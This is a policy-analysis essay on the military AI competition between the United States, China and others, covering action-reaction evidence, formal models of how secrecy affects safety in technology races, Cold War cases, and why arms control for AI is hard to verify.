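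Li Hao and Du Yanbo cautioned against haste in 2022, warning that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could do more harm than good, bringing "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Such warnings are rare in the sample.

These articles are good evidence that Chinese specialists noticed American programmes and that many felt threatened by them, but weaker evidence of why China's government acted. The study used only open sources, so it contains no internal documents and does not represent the PLA's official position. It also ends in 2022. The writers had something to gain, since an engineer at a state arms company who says that China must catch up is also asking for money for that company. In Richardson's terms, some of what looks like a reaction to a rival's arms (k) may come from motives that don't depend on the rival's arms (g).

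The study also does not compare its sample with Chinese articles on other military subjects, such as submarines or logistics, which might mention the United States just as often. "Intelligentised" warfare became an official phrase during these years, so part of the increase in the counts may come from writers adopting a fashionable word. Mentions of the United States do not necessarily show fear, since the study found that Chinese writers treated it as a model as well as a rival. A military might copy an American idea simply because it seems to work.

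### AlphaGo and older Chinese plans

One of the events that alarmed the PLA most came from civilian research. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The most cited article in the Lancaster sample, which a Chinese army research fund supported, explains how AlphaGo works and what it might mean for military command. The PLA's Joint Staff Department later cited the match as showing what AI could do for operational command and war-gaming.

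According to the Hoover essay, AlphaGo also helped persuade the Chinese government to give AI strong state support. Later in 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI and a national research plan. Many Chinese strategists took these as a sign that the United States was making AI a national priority. In July 2017 China released its own plan, with the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Some analysts thought it closely resembled the American documents. The Chinese plan mentions military command and equipment, but it covers the whole economy.

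A country's commercial AI research can also alarm its rivals, even if the government restrains its military laboratories. If the Pentagon had cancelled the Third Offset in 2015, AlphaGo would still have won its match, and Chinese officers would still have seen what similar software might do for a commander.

China also had military reasons of its own. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, studied articles in the PLA's official newspaper and on its website. The writers consistently thought China was well behind the United States, and they cited the Third Offset and other American initiatives as reasons to move faster. But Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, found that the uses they wanted for AI followed from older Chinese doctrine. Since the early 2000s the PLA had planned to win by paralysing an enemy's information networks before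 destroying its forces piece by piece. AI offered a faster way to find the weak points in those networks. American planners, by contrast, tended to think of AI as a way to make attacks on enemy forces more effective.

Dahm's finding could suggest that China would have pursued military AI even without an American programme to imitate. A state plan known as 863 supported early Chinese work on AI from the late 1980s. But the PLA developed its doctrine largely with the US military in mind, so the doctrine is better described as a long-standing reaction to American power than as a reaction to American AI.

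The Third Offset probably made China's military AI programme more urgent. Chinese specialists noticed the US strategy within weeks, wrote about it for years and had official support for their views by 2017. It is much harder to say what would have happened without it, because AlphaGo and the PLA's own doctrine also gave China reasons to pursue military AI.

### What the Chinese military wants to buy

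Purchase requests are better evidence of priorities than essays because someone has to set aside money for them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

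Many of the requests are easiest to explain as responses to the United States. The PLA repeatedly asked for technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea and to counteract American space systems, areas in which the US military has long had an advantage. Other requests were for software to direct large numbers of uncrewed systems, including one to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

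Other requests have more to do with conditions inside China. The PLA wants software that helps commanders make decisions, partly because it does not trust the judgement of its own officers. It asked for systems that recognise people by their faces or the way they walk, which could be used to protect military bases but also to monitor the population. It also asked for tools to recover deleted data from phones and to give people risk scores based on the websites they had registered with. An army with no foreign rivals might want most of this, and it would also need the routine tools for maintaining computer networks requested in many of the notices.

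The researchers did not count requests by purpose, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so the study does not show what share of the PLA's demand for AI is about the United States. They also saw only unclassified requests and could not tell which led to working systems. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.

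The naval requests support the idea of action-reaction, but a Chinese officer who wants AI to find American submarines is reacting to the submarines. Many of them were at sea before the Third Offset, and the officer would have good reason to look for them even if the Pentagon had never spent money on AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), an earlier CSET study, likewise describes China's aim as a force that can compete with the US military as a whole. American defence AI research is one part of what China is trying to match or counter, and perhaps not the largest.

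### How the United States reacted to China

According to the Hoover essay, American defence leaders adopted the Third Offset because China and Russia had built better networks of sensors and command systems, along with weapons that could keep US forces at a distance. China had developed many of those weapons in response to American strength, including what it saw in the Gulf War. Readers will therefore conclude that China reacted to the United States if the account starts in 2014, but could conclude the opposite if it starts a few years earlier.

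In 2014, however, the American planners were worried mainly about missiles and the systems that guide them, not Chinese AI, and they turned to AI as part of the answer. They may also have had domestic reasons. Fan noted that the strategy could help the US military obtain a larger research budget while Congress was restricting defence spending. The Pentagon had also been funding AI research since the 1960s, so competition with China can explain why that work grew or changed direction but not why it exists.

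The most detailed evidence of an American reaction to Chinese technology policy comes from Kot's history of US export controls. Kot uses process tracing, which follows a single case step by step to see whether the supposed cause led to the effect. Kot argues that Washington tightened its controls as it became less able to separate China's civilian companies from its military.

For most of the period after 1989, the United States tried to sell to Chinese civilians but not to the PLA. Under rules from 1996, a Chinese civilian buyer could import without a licence a computer more than three times as powerful as a military buyer could. Officials could defend this policy because China was giving private business more freedom and its state companies more independence. As late as 2020, about $22.6 billion of US exports to China involved controlled dual-use technologies, and almost 98 per cent of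 those were shipped without a licence.

Xi's policy of military-civil fusion undermined this approach, and the PLA turned to private companies for AI in particular. Kot cites a study of the PLA's AI contracts from 2020 in which private technology companies made up about 61 per cent of the known suppliers. The United States responded by adding more Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The number listed for supporting the Chinese military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. The United States named military-civil fusion in its official reasons for listing 175 Chinese companies. The chip restrictions of October 2022 went further by covering the whole country instead of individual buyers.

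American officials named a specific Chinese policy in legal documents and changed their rules, which is stronger evidence than a speech about the China threat. The Chinese policy was itself partly a response to the United States, since Chinese planners had closely studied how the Pentagon works with private industry.

But Kot accepts that existing American hostility towards China could explain the pattern instead, by causing both the restrictions and the belief that Chinese companies were extensions of the military. Hostility had this effect after China entered the Korean War, when the United States banned almost all trade and made no serious attempt to separate civilian from military buyers. Economic rivalry also played a part. When the United States put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, its main official reason was violations of sanctions on Iran, but Kot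 thinks pressure over trade talks also influenced the decision. The two countries have also had trade disputes over goods with little military value.

A bigger problem with applying Kot's evidence to military AI is that export controls do not add drones or algorithms to the US arsenal. In Richardson's terms, they are meant to hold down y, the rival's arms, while an arms build-up raises x, the country's own. Kot did not study in detail how either country built up its own AI industry, or how China interpreted American conduct. The thesis shows that the United States reacts to Chinese technology policy, but not that the Pentagon expanded its own AI research for the same reason.

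The CSET procurement study found that the PLA wants AI to track ships and interfere with satellites. In response, Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in deception and in ways to defeat Chinese sensors. They also see China's short deadlines as a reason for the Pentagon to buy technology faster. So far these are only researchers' recommendations, but if the government follows them, Chinese requests for experimental software will have led to new American programmes.

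The evidence that the United States is reacting to its rivals is therefore strong for export controls and the general direction of military planning. It is weaker for the size of the AI programme, which domestic factors could also explain.

### Ukraine, Russia and European rearmament

Wars can make governments want military AI even if they ignore their rivals' research. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) calls Ukraine the clearest case of a war serving as a laboratory for AI, and reports that the war has cut development cycles from years to months.

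Jamming has led both Russia and Ukraine to want drones that can recognise a target and finish an attack without a pilot. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry small commercial Nvidia computers for this last stage of flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video, and in 2024 it was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

This is the simplest form of action-reaction. Each army sees the other's new methods at the front and suffers immediately if it fails to answer them. But Russia and Ukraine are reacting to weapons in use, not to reports of a research programme. Their experience shows how fast states can react during a war, but it is weaker evidence of what two rivals will do in peacetime.

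There is too little evidence to say whether American research has affected Russia's longer-term plans for military AI. The United States aimed the Third Offset at Russia as well as China, and Russian planners had reason to take it seriously. Since 2022, however, the need to get through Ukrainian defences has been enough to explain much of Russia's work on drones. That work relies heavily on foreign technology. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. North Korea has also agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory.

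European rearmament is also a reaction to a rival, but mainly to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. European governments would have wanted more weapons after the invasion even if Russia had used no AI. The use of drones in Ukraine helps explain which weapons they are buying. Domestic motives, such as the hope of jobs and exports, also contribute.

The lessons of the war in Ukraine have spread beyond Europe. Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a learning community whose members exchange battlefield experience and develop systems together. Russia has used Iranian Shahed drones in Ukraine, and Iran has applied what it learned to weapons for the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other militaries that watched the war have moved money into autonomous systems and drone defences, which a country can do without having a particular rival in mind.

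States respond more to a rival's weapon that has worked in war than to a rival's research programme. Military planners often cannot see what a rival's laboratory is doing, and most experimental projects fail, but in a war they can see which weapon destroyed a tank and how much that weapon cost. The Gulf War had this effect on China in 1991. The jamming of Ukrainian forces in the earlier fighting with Russia may have had a similar effect on the United States. Wood describes a 2016 article in which three researchers at a Chinese state aerospace company thought the jamming had pushed the Americans towards systems that could work better without outside signals.

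Kempkey and colleagues are cautious about this explanation, noting that militaries may simply be modernising in parallel and that much of the investment in autonomous systems may owe little to any particular war. Some of that investment began before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as did the Third Offset, AlphaGo and Xi's call for military AI.

Battlefield demand is probably the better explanation for the recent rush to buy cheap drones, especially in Europe. It explains much less of the competition between the United States and China, which would probably fight at sea and in space. China has learned a great deal about drones from the war in Ukraine, but it is interested in finding submarines because of the US Navy.

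## Does secrecy about capabilities make a technology race more dangerous?

States can rarely see into a rival's laboratories, so they have to guess how far its research has got, and a wrong guess can be dangerous. A state that wrongly thinks it is behind may field a new weapon before the weapon is safe. Two states that disagree about which is stronger may both expect to win a war, and end up fighting one that better information would have prevented.

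Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a mathematical model in which openness about capabilities makes a race safer overall unless a small lead is enough to win. Rivals who learn that they are far apart may relax, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners to get ahead.

### How the model works

Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful but risky military technology. Each has a fixed research capability, x, which reflects things like its wealth and military spending. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. If a state with s = 0.8 wins, it has an 80 per cent chance of using the technology successfully and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms both states. Only the winner's safety level matters, because only the winner uses the technology.

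Safety work slows a state down. Its performance in the race, k, is its capability minus its safety:

k = x − s

The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but luck also plays a part. The first state's chance of winning is:

P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Each side is equally likely to win when m is 0, while the slightest lead almost guarantees victory when m is very large.

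A state receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, it receives 1 − η, where η (the Greek letter eta) stands for enmity. At η = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The first state's expected payoff is therefore:

s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂

Suppose both states have x = 1 and s = 0.8, and η = 1. Each has an even chance of winning and an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The table shows what happens if the first state cuts its safety to 0.6.

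| Choice | First state's chance of winning | Its expected payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states keep s = 0.8 | 50% | 0.40 | 20% |
| The first cuts to 0.6, m = 2 | 60% | 0.36 | 32% |
| The first cuts to 0.6, m = 20 | 98% | 0.59 | 40% |

At m = 2, the extra chance of winning from the cut does not make up for the extra risk. At m = 20 it easily does, but the second state is left with only a 2 per cent chance of winning, so it has a strong reason to cut its own safety too. If it also goes down to 0.6, the chances are even again, each state expects 0.30, and the risk of disaster is still 40 per cent. Both would have done better by staying at 0.8, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

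The cuts continue below 0.6 because each state can still gain by going slightly lower than the other. Under the formula, two equal states that know they are equal settle at s = 2/(mη), or 1 if that is smaller. At m = 20, safety falls to 0.1, the risk of disaster is 90 per cent, and each state expects a payoff of 0.05. At m = 2, both states raise their safety to 1 and the risk disappears.

### What each state knows

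Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the "unknown" case, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. This case is never more dangerous than the one in which each state knows only its own capability, because a state that does not know whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting corners will help it. But the unknown case is not very realistic, since governments usually know something about what their own laboratories can do.

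The "private" case, in which each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, is closest to a race between secret programmes. States with high capability choose high safety because they will probably win anyway, while those with low capability take big safety risks. Most of the danger comes from the chance that one of these weaker states wins.

In the "public" case, each state knows its own capability and its rival's, and the outcome depends on the gap between the two. The table gives the model's results for a very decisive race (m = 20) between bitter enemies (η = 1).

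| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 90% | 54% |
| 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

The laggard takes extreme risks in every row, but this matters less as the gap grows, because the laggard rarely wins. The leader can be careful once it is far enough ahead. When m is only 2, the gap makes much less difference, with the risk at zero for equal states and under 10 per cent at the other two gaps.

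The effect of openness is easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. A state with capability x = 1 that faces a bitter enemy of unknown capability will choose a safety level of 0.5. It will lower this to 0 if it learns that its enemy also has x = 1, and raise it to 1 if it learns that its enemy has x = 0. Openness replaces a moderate risk with either a very large one or none, so its overall effect depends on how often rivals turn out to be close in capability.

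The effect of secrecy also depends on how decisive the race is, which the model represents as m. Emery-Xu and colleagues ran the model with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44. The race was safer with public capabilities than with private ones when m was below 6, and more dangerous when m was above 6. A race is already quite decisive at m = 6, where a state that cuts its safety by 0.2 against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 77 per cent.

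The switch happens because cutting safety affects the result most when two rivals are level. In a decisive race, rivals who know they are level therefore have a huge incentive to cut safety. As the race becomes less decisive, that incentive shrinks quickly and they become careful again. In a secret race, weak states cut corners because they expect to be behind, and they change their behaviour much more slowly as the race becomes less decisive.

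### An earlier warning about information

Emery-Xu and colleagues were revising a better-known result from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The basic trade-off is the same, and each team's score is its capability minus its safety. But the race involves no luck, which corresponds to an infinite m in the later model, so the team with the highest score always wins.

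Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information increases the danger, an effect they called "the curse of too much information". Their own formulas give more mixed results. The table applies the formulas to two teams. The highest possible capability, μ (mu), measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

| Enmity and highest capability | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
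| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.9, μ = 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Once they know their own, Armstrong and colleagues noted, learning each other's can reduce the risk if both enmity and μ are low. When μ is high, secrecy is safer because it leads to high risk only if both teams happen to be weak, which is less likely than the two being close in capability, the condition that makes openness dangerous.

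The middle row uses the same values as the later model's main example. When luck plays no part in the race, secrecy is almost exactly as dangerous as openness. So even when a race is as decisive as possible, secrecy does not necessarily make it safer.

Armstrong and colleagues showed that openness about capabilities can make a race safer when enmity between the rivals is low. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it can also do so between bitter enemies, as long as luck plays a large enough part in who wins. Research usually involves a lot of luck, especially at an early stage, so the Emery-Xu model is a better guide to most real programmes.

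### States that are behind

In both models, each state makes one choice and the race ends, but real governments can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states will deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. Its results make the idea of a calming gap less reassuring.

A laggard that is far behind the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A laggard that is very hostile and not far behind may gamble on an unsafe version because this is its best chance of winning. If it catches up, it can compete without taking such a large risk, and the danger to both states falls.

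Openness about capabilities can either calm or alarm a state that learns it is behind. The state may give up on the technology and spend its money elsewhere if it is hopelessly behind, but it may rush if it is only slightly behind a bitter enemy. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model shows a milder version of this effect. At m = 2, equal rivals take no risks, but a laggard with a gap of 0.55 cuts its safety to about 0.76.

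Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can backfire. If states have avoided the most powerful version of a weapon because it is too risky, a partial safety improvement may persuade them to use it. Sharing safety research with a rival can therefore do harm, although the improvement helps if the states would have used the weapon anyway.

### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, is the best-known case of a race against a hidden rival. American leaders did not know how far Germany had got, and it was in fact far behind. Albert Einstein had signed a letter in 1939 warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

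Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this uncertainty partly explains why the United States put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some of them kept worrying until after the first test, Trinity.

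The case also shows how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much difference extra effort would make. Scientists in several countries were still publishing their work on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American officials could forecast roughly when they would have a bomb. They spent heavily, and by 1944 the project had cost the equivalent of 0.4 per cent of the US economy.

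If each side had known the state of the other's bomb programme in 1942, the United States might have been able to slow down. But Germany would also have learned that the Americans thought a bomb was possible and were building one, and might have tried harder. The safest outcome for the United States would have been to know about Germany's programme without Germany knowing about the American one, a one-sided case that the model does not include.

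The race with Germany cannot by itself explain the Trinity test, which took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Fear of a German bomb can explain why the project began and why it moved so fast. But when the United States went ahead with the test, it was still at war with Japan, and a huge organisation had spent years working towards that day.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the missile race of the 1950s, in which the Soviet Union combined secrecy with bluff. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

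This is a clear case of secrecy feeding an arms race, much like Britain's four extra battleships in 1909. It is weaker evidence that openness can end one, because the United States knew in 1961 that it was well ahead, yet had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Either better information came too late to stop the programme, or there were other reasons to continue it.

Two other cases count against the idea that secrecy makes a race more dangerous. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority, but he then hurried the American programme, and the first US satellite followed four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

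These cases show that the effects in the model are plausible, but they are a weak test of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of secrecy or openness with a large or small gap. The South African case is also about whether rivals enter a race, which the model assumes they do. And a failed satellite launch mostly harms the country that launched it, whereas the model is about disasters that harm everyone.

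### Secrecy and the risk of war

A state may handle its new weapon safely and still end up in a war because its rival misjudged its strength. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, explain why states hide their arms anyway. In their models, two states start with no secrets from each other, decide how much to invest in their forces, then bargain, and fight if the talks fail. Each state does best by keeping the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

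Suppose a state holds an island that a rival demands, and it can't tell whether the rival has armed. If the holder always gave in, the rival could save money by not arming and still get the island, so the holder would stop giving in. But if the holder never gave in, the rival might find it worthwhile to arm and take the island by force. Both states therefore have to be unpredictable, and sometimes the holder refuses a demand it thinks is a bluff and ends up at war.

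This kind of secrecy is a choice, because states often have easy ways to prove their strength. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, gives the example of the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who in 1887 showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria and got Russia to accept his terms.

Some weapons stop working once the other side knows about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. A new tank is still useful after a rival has seen it, but a cyberattack that depends on a flaw in the rival's missiles is useless once the rival fixes the flaw. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who found countermeasures, and the United States took years to regain some of its tracking ability.

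A state that keeps such a weapon secret cannot use it to deter a rival. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they may be able to replace it and if they doubt that the rival can counter it.

Much military AI probably belongs in this category. Suppose an army has software that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images. If a rival learns which features the software looks for, it can paint its launchers differently or build decoys with those features. The army could prove that its software works by showing which launchers it has found, but that would also show the rival which hiding places had failed.

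A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon can do without revealing how it does it. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's later article, and the United States seems to have managed it with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The Soviets knew that stealth worked, but American intelligence reportedly fed them false details about it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. Holmes adds that very secret weapons may perform badly in war because their users never get to practise with them in realistic conditions.

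Unlike the public case in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where both states know the truth, disclosure of this kind lets governments choose what to show, and they often want the rival to react. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, the United States unveiled its B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft partly to make the Soviet Union waste money. If that worked, openness increased Soviet arms spending. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, likewise describe China and Russia as selectively revealing advanced weapons to make rivals rethink the military balance.

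AI makes misjudgements about the military balance more likely. AI systems are hard to count, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that tests of their abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had broken into its computer networks. Ending secrecy would remove only part of this uncertainty, because even developers often do not know how well a system will work in war.

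Governments can also hide capabilities from their own planners. Green and Long describe American war games in which many players lacked access to some of the relevant secret programmes. The organisers told them only that certain weapons existed and would work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust". States that do not know their own strength are the most careful in the model, but in a real crisis a leader whose advisers do not know what the country's weapons can do may not be careful at all.

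### How well the model fits military AI

The race for military AI lacks the fairly clear finish line that the race for the atomic bomb had, because military AI ranges from drone navigation to missile warning and no single event decides who has won. A state that comes second with a new targeting system will still deploy its own version, so the safety of both systems matters.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found a higher risk of disaster in a version of the model where the loser's safety also matters. For two equal enemies at m = 4, the risk is 50 per cent if only the winner's safety matters and 75 per cent if both matter equally. Each state is less willing to make sacrifices for safety when its own efforts provide only half of the protection.

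On the other hand, because military AI has many separate uses, each contest matters less. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not expect states to take great risks over a new fighter jet or tank, even against a bitter rival, because coming second would do them little harm. Most military AI is closer to a fighter jet than to the first atomic bomb. No government would risk a catastrophe, for example, to get better truck-maintenance software six months early.

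Opinions differ on how decisive the competition is overall. In 2017 President Putin said that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world", which implies that it is very decisive. Paul Scharre thinks the military that reorganises itself best will win, which implies that the competition is much less decisive, since a laboratory's short lead would matter little. If Scharre is right, openness should make the competition safer.

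Beliefs about how decisive a technology would be may matter more than the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid progress could persuade governments to take unnecessary risks. Their example, in 2023, was excitement about language models, and they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is weaker now, because Rendall and colleagues report that many expect human-level AI within ten years. Even so, a government could easily make the mistake of thinking that faster progress in general-purpose AI proves a small lead would win a war.

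Rivals may also disagree about how decisive the race is, although the model assumes that both know. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on the AI Prospects blog, argues that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. A state that thinks the race is slow and uncertain might publish its results to ease tensions, but a rival that thinks the race is nearly over might see them as a reason to hurry.

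The model assumes that capabilities stay fixed, so a state that reveals its capability does not make its rival any stronger. This assumption is especially unrealistic for AI. Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project probably brought forward the Soviet bomb by a year or two, and software is much easier to copy than a bomb. Anyone with the computers to run a stolen AI model can use it, without the factory that a stolen missile design would require.

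Openness about AI can therefore close the gap that was supposed to keep the leader from taking risks. In the decisive race described earlier, moving from a gap of 1.09 to a tie raises the risk from 5 to 90 per cent. This is more of a worry if the state publishes the method or the model itself than if it discloses only how well a system performs. But if copying keeps every lead short, winning is worth less and there is less reason to take risks for it.

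Making a weapon safer can also improve its performance. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicles is both unsafe and ineffective, so testing that helps fix the problem improves both. Safety and performance are more likely to conflict when safeguards such as human approval slow down a system that otherwise works well. Testing can also involve a trade-off when rapid deployment matters most, because even useful tests take time.

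In the model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the bitterest possible enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit in a similar model of the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each state either pauses or races, and if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In one example, with two equal states and a fairly decisive race, each is willing to pause if the other does, as long as a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state to pause while its rival races, a catastrophe has to be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Governments that fear a catastrophe enough may therefore hold back even in a close race.

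A failed drone programme is nowhere near that bad, so the result applies better to AI that might escape human control or help to start a nuclear war. Roussel and colleagues also assume that states know how large the gap between them is. They suspect that more uncertainty about it would make pausing more attractive, which fits the older warning about information.

Secrecy can also affect which technologies get developed. *Secret Innovation*, a study that combines a formal model with Cold War cases, argues that secrecy helps risky but promising projects get through their early stages. Managers in an open organisation refuse to approve such projects because they fear the political consequences, whereas researchers in a secret one can run a trial first and use the results to win approval. The cases include MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control. A race between secret programmes may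 therefore include dangerous projects that would never have begun in the open.

A model like that of Emery-Xu and colleagues can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. This is enough to refute the claims that secrecy always makes a race more dangerous and that openness always does. It cannot show how likely a disaster is in military AI, because nobody has measured m, η or the gap between the United States and China. The percentages are useful only for comparing imaginary races.

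The model also cannot show that secrecy causes an arms race, because its two states are already racing on fixed budgets. The evidence that it does is historical, and the missile race is the clearest example. In military AI, the case for openness is strongest for early research and for systems where a short lead matters little, provided that disclosure does not give rivals the technology itself. The case is weakest for tools that a rival could copy in a day or defeat as soon as it understood them.

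## Why is it hard for rivals to reassure each other about military AI?

A government could reassure a rival by proving that its AI is for civilian use, or that its military AI stays within agreed limits. Rivals have managed this with other technologies, including battleships in the 1920s and nuclear missiles in the 1970s. AI is harder because an outsider can't easily tell what a model is for, and foreign inspectors who looked closely enough to find out would also see things the state needs to hide.

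### Distinguishability and integration

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory that uses two properties of dual-use technologies to explain why states manage to limit some of them but not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. Battleships have heavy armour and huge guns, so they are easy to tell apart from cargo ships. But a vat that makes vaccines can also grow a biological weapon. When military and civilian uses look alike, a state needs much more monitoring to be sure that its rival is not cheating.

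Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Aircraft, which have hundreds of uses, are more integrated than long-range rockets, which have only a few. The more integrated a technology is, the more secrets monitoring reveals. Suppose two countries ban armed drones and inspect each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors may find no armed drones, but they could learn how quickly the other country could start building them in a war and which factories to bomb first. They may also learn the design of a better battery.

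Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Five changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Cases | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements in both cases |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6 | Nuclear material | Agreements in three cases; states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections |
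| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16 | Battleships | Agreements in many cases, often without inspections |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 5 | Space technology after 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of verification |

They call the last combination the "dead zone". States there need close inspections to detect cheating but cannot afford what the inspections would reveal.

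Arms control agreements became easier to reach for missiles over time, but harder for space technology. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviets used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft as for missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because Soviet missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits for missiles.

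Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could tell which satellites were military. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted it to cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the shuttle civilian but struggled to prove it. The talks stalled, yet the two governments signed a new missile treaty in June 1979. This is good evidence for the theory, because bad relations alone cannot explain why one negotiation failed and the other succeeded.

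There is less evidence for the dead zone as a whole, which contains only five cases, one of them motor vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that only improve or support weapons, such as electricity and stealth, partly because states gain little from limiting them. General-purpose AI resembles electricity more than a missile, so their forecast that AI will fall into the dead zone extrapolates beyond their data. The forecast is still plausible, because military and civilian AI differ mainly in their code, and the same code may run in many other systems that a state wants to protect.

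### Where different kinds of military AI fit

Large general-purpose models and most small drones belong in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe judged that outsiders could easily tell early military drones from civilian technology, but they put drones in the dead zone from 2006, as cheap commercial drones spread.

A large uncrewed warship carries missile launchers, takes years to build and is visible from space, so rivals could limit the number of such ships much as they once limited battleships. They could not limit the ships' autonomy in the same way, because it depends on software.

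AI in nuclear command systems fits the scheme badly. It has very few uses, so in theory states should tolerate inspections, as they do at nuclear fuel plants. But an inspector checking a command system for AI would also see how the country orders a nuclear strike, and no nuclear power would allow that.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely limit their arms because monitoring reveals too much. They consider the common explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side monitor it. With good enough monitoring, even hostile states can agree to limits without trusting each other.

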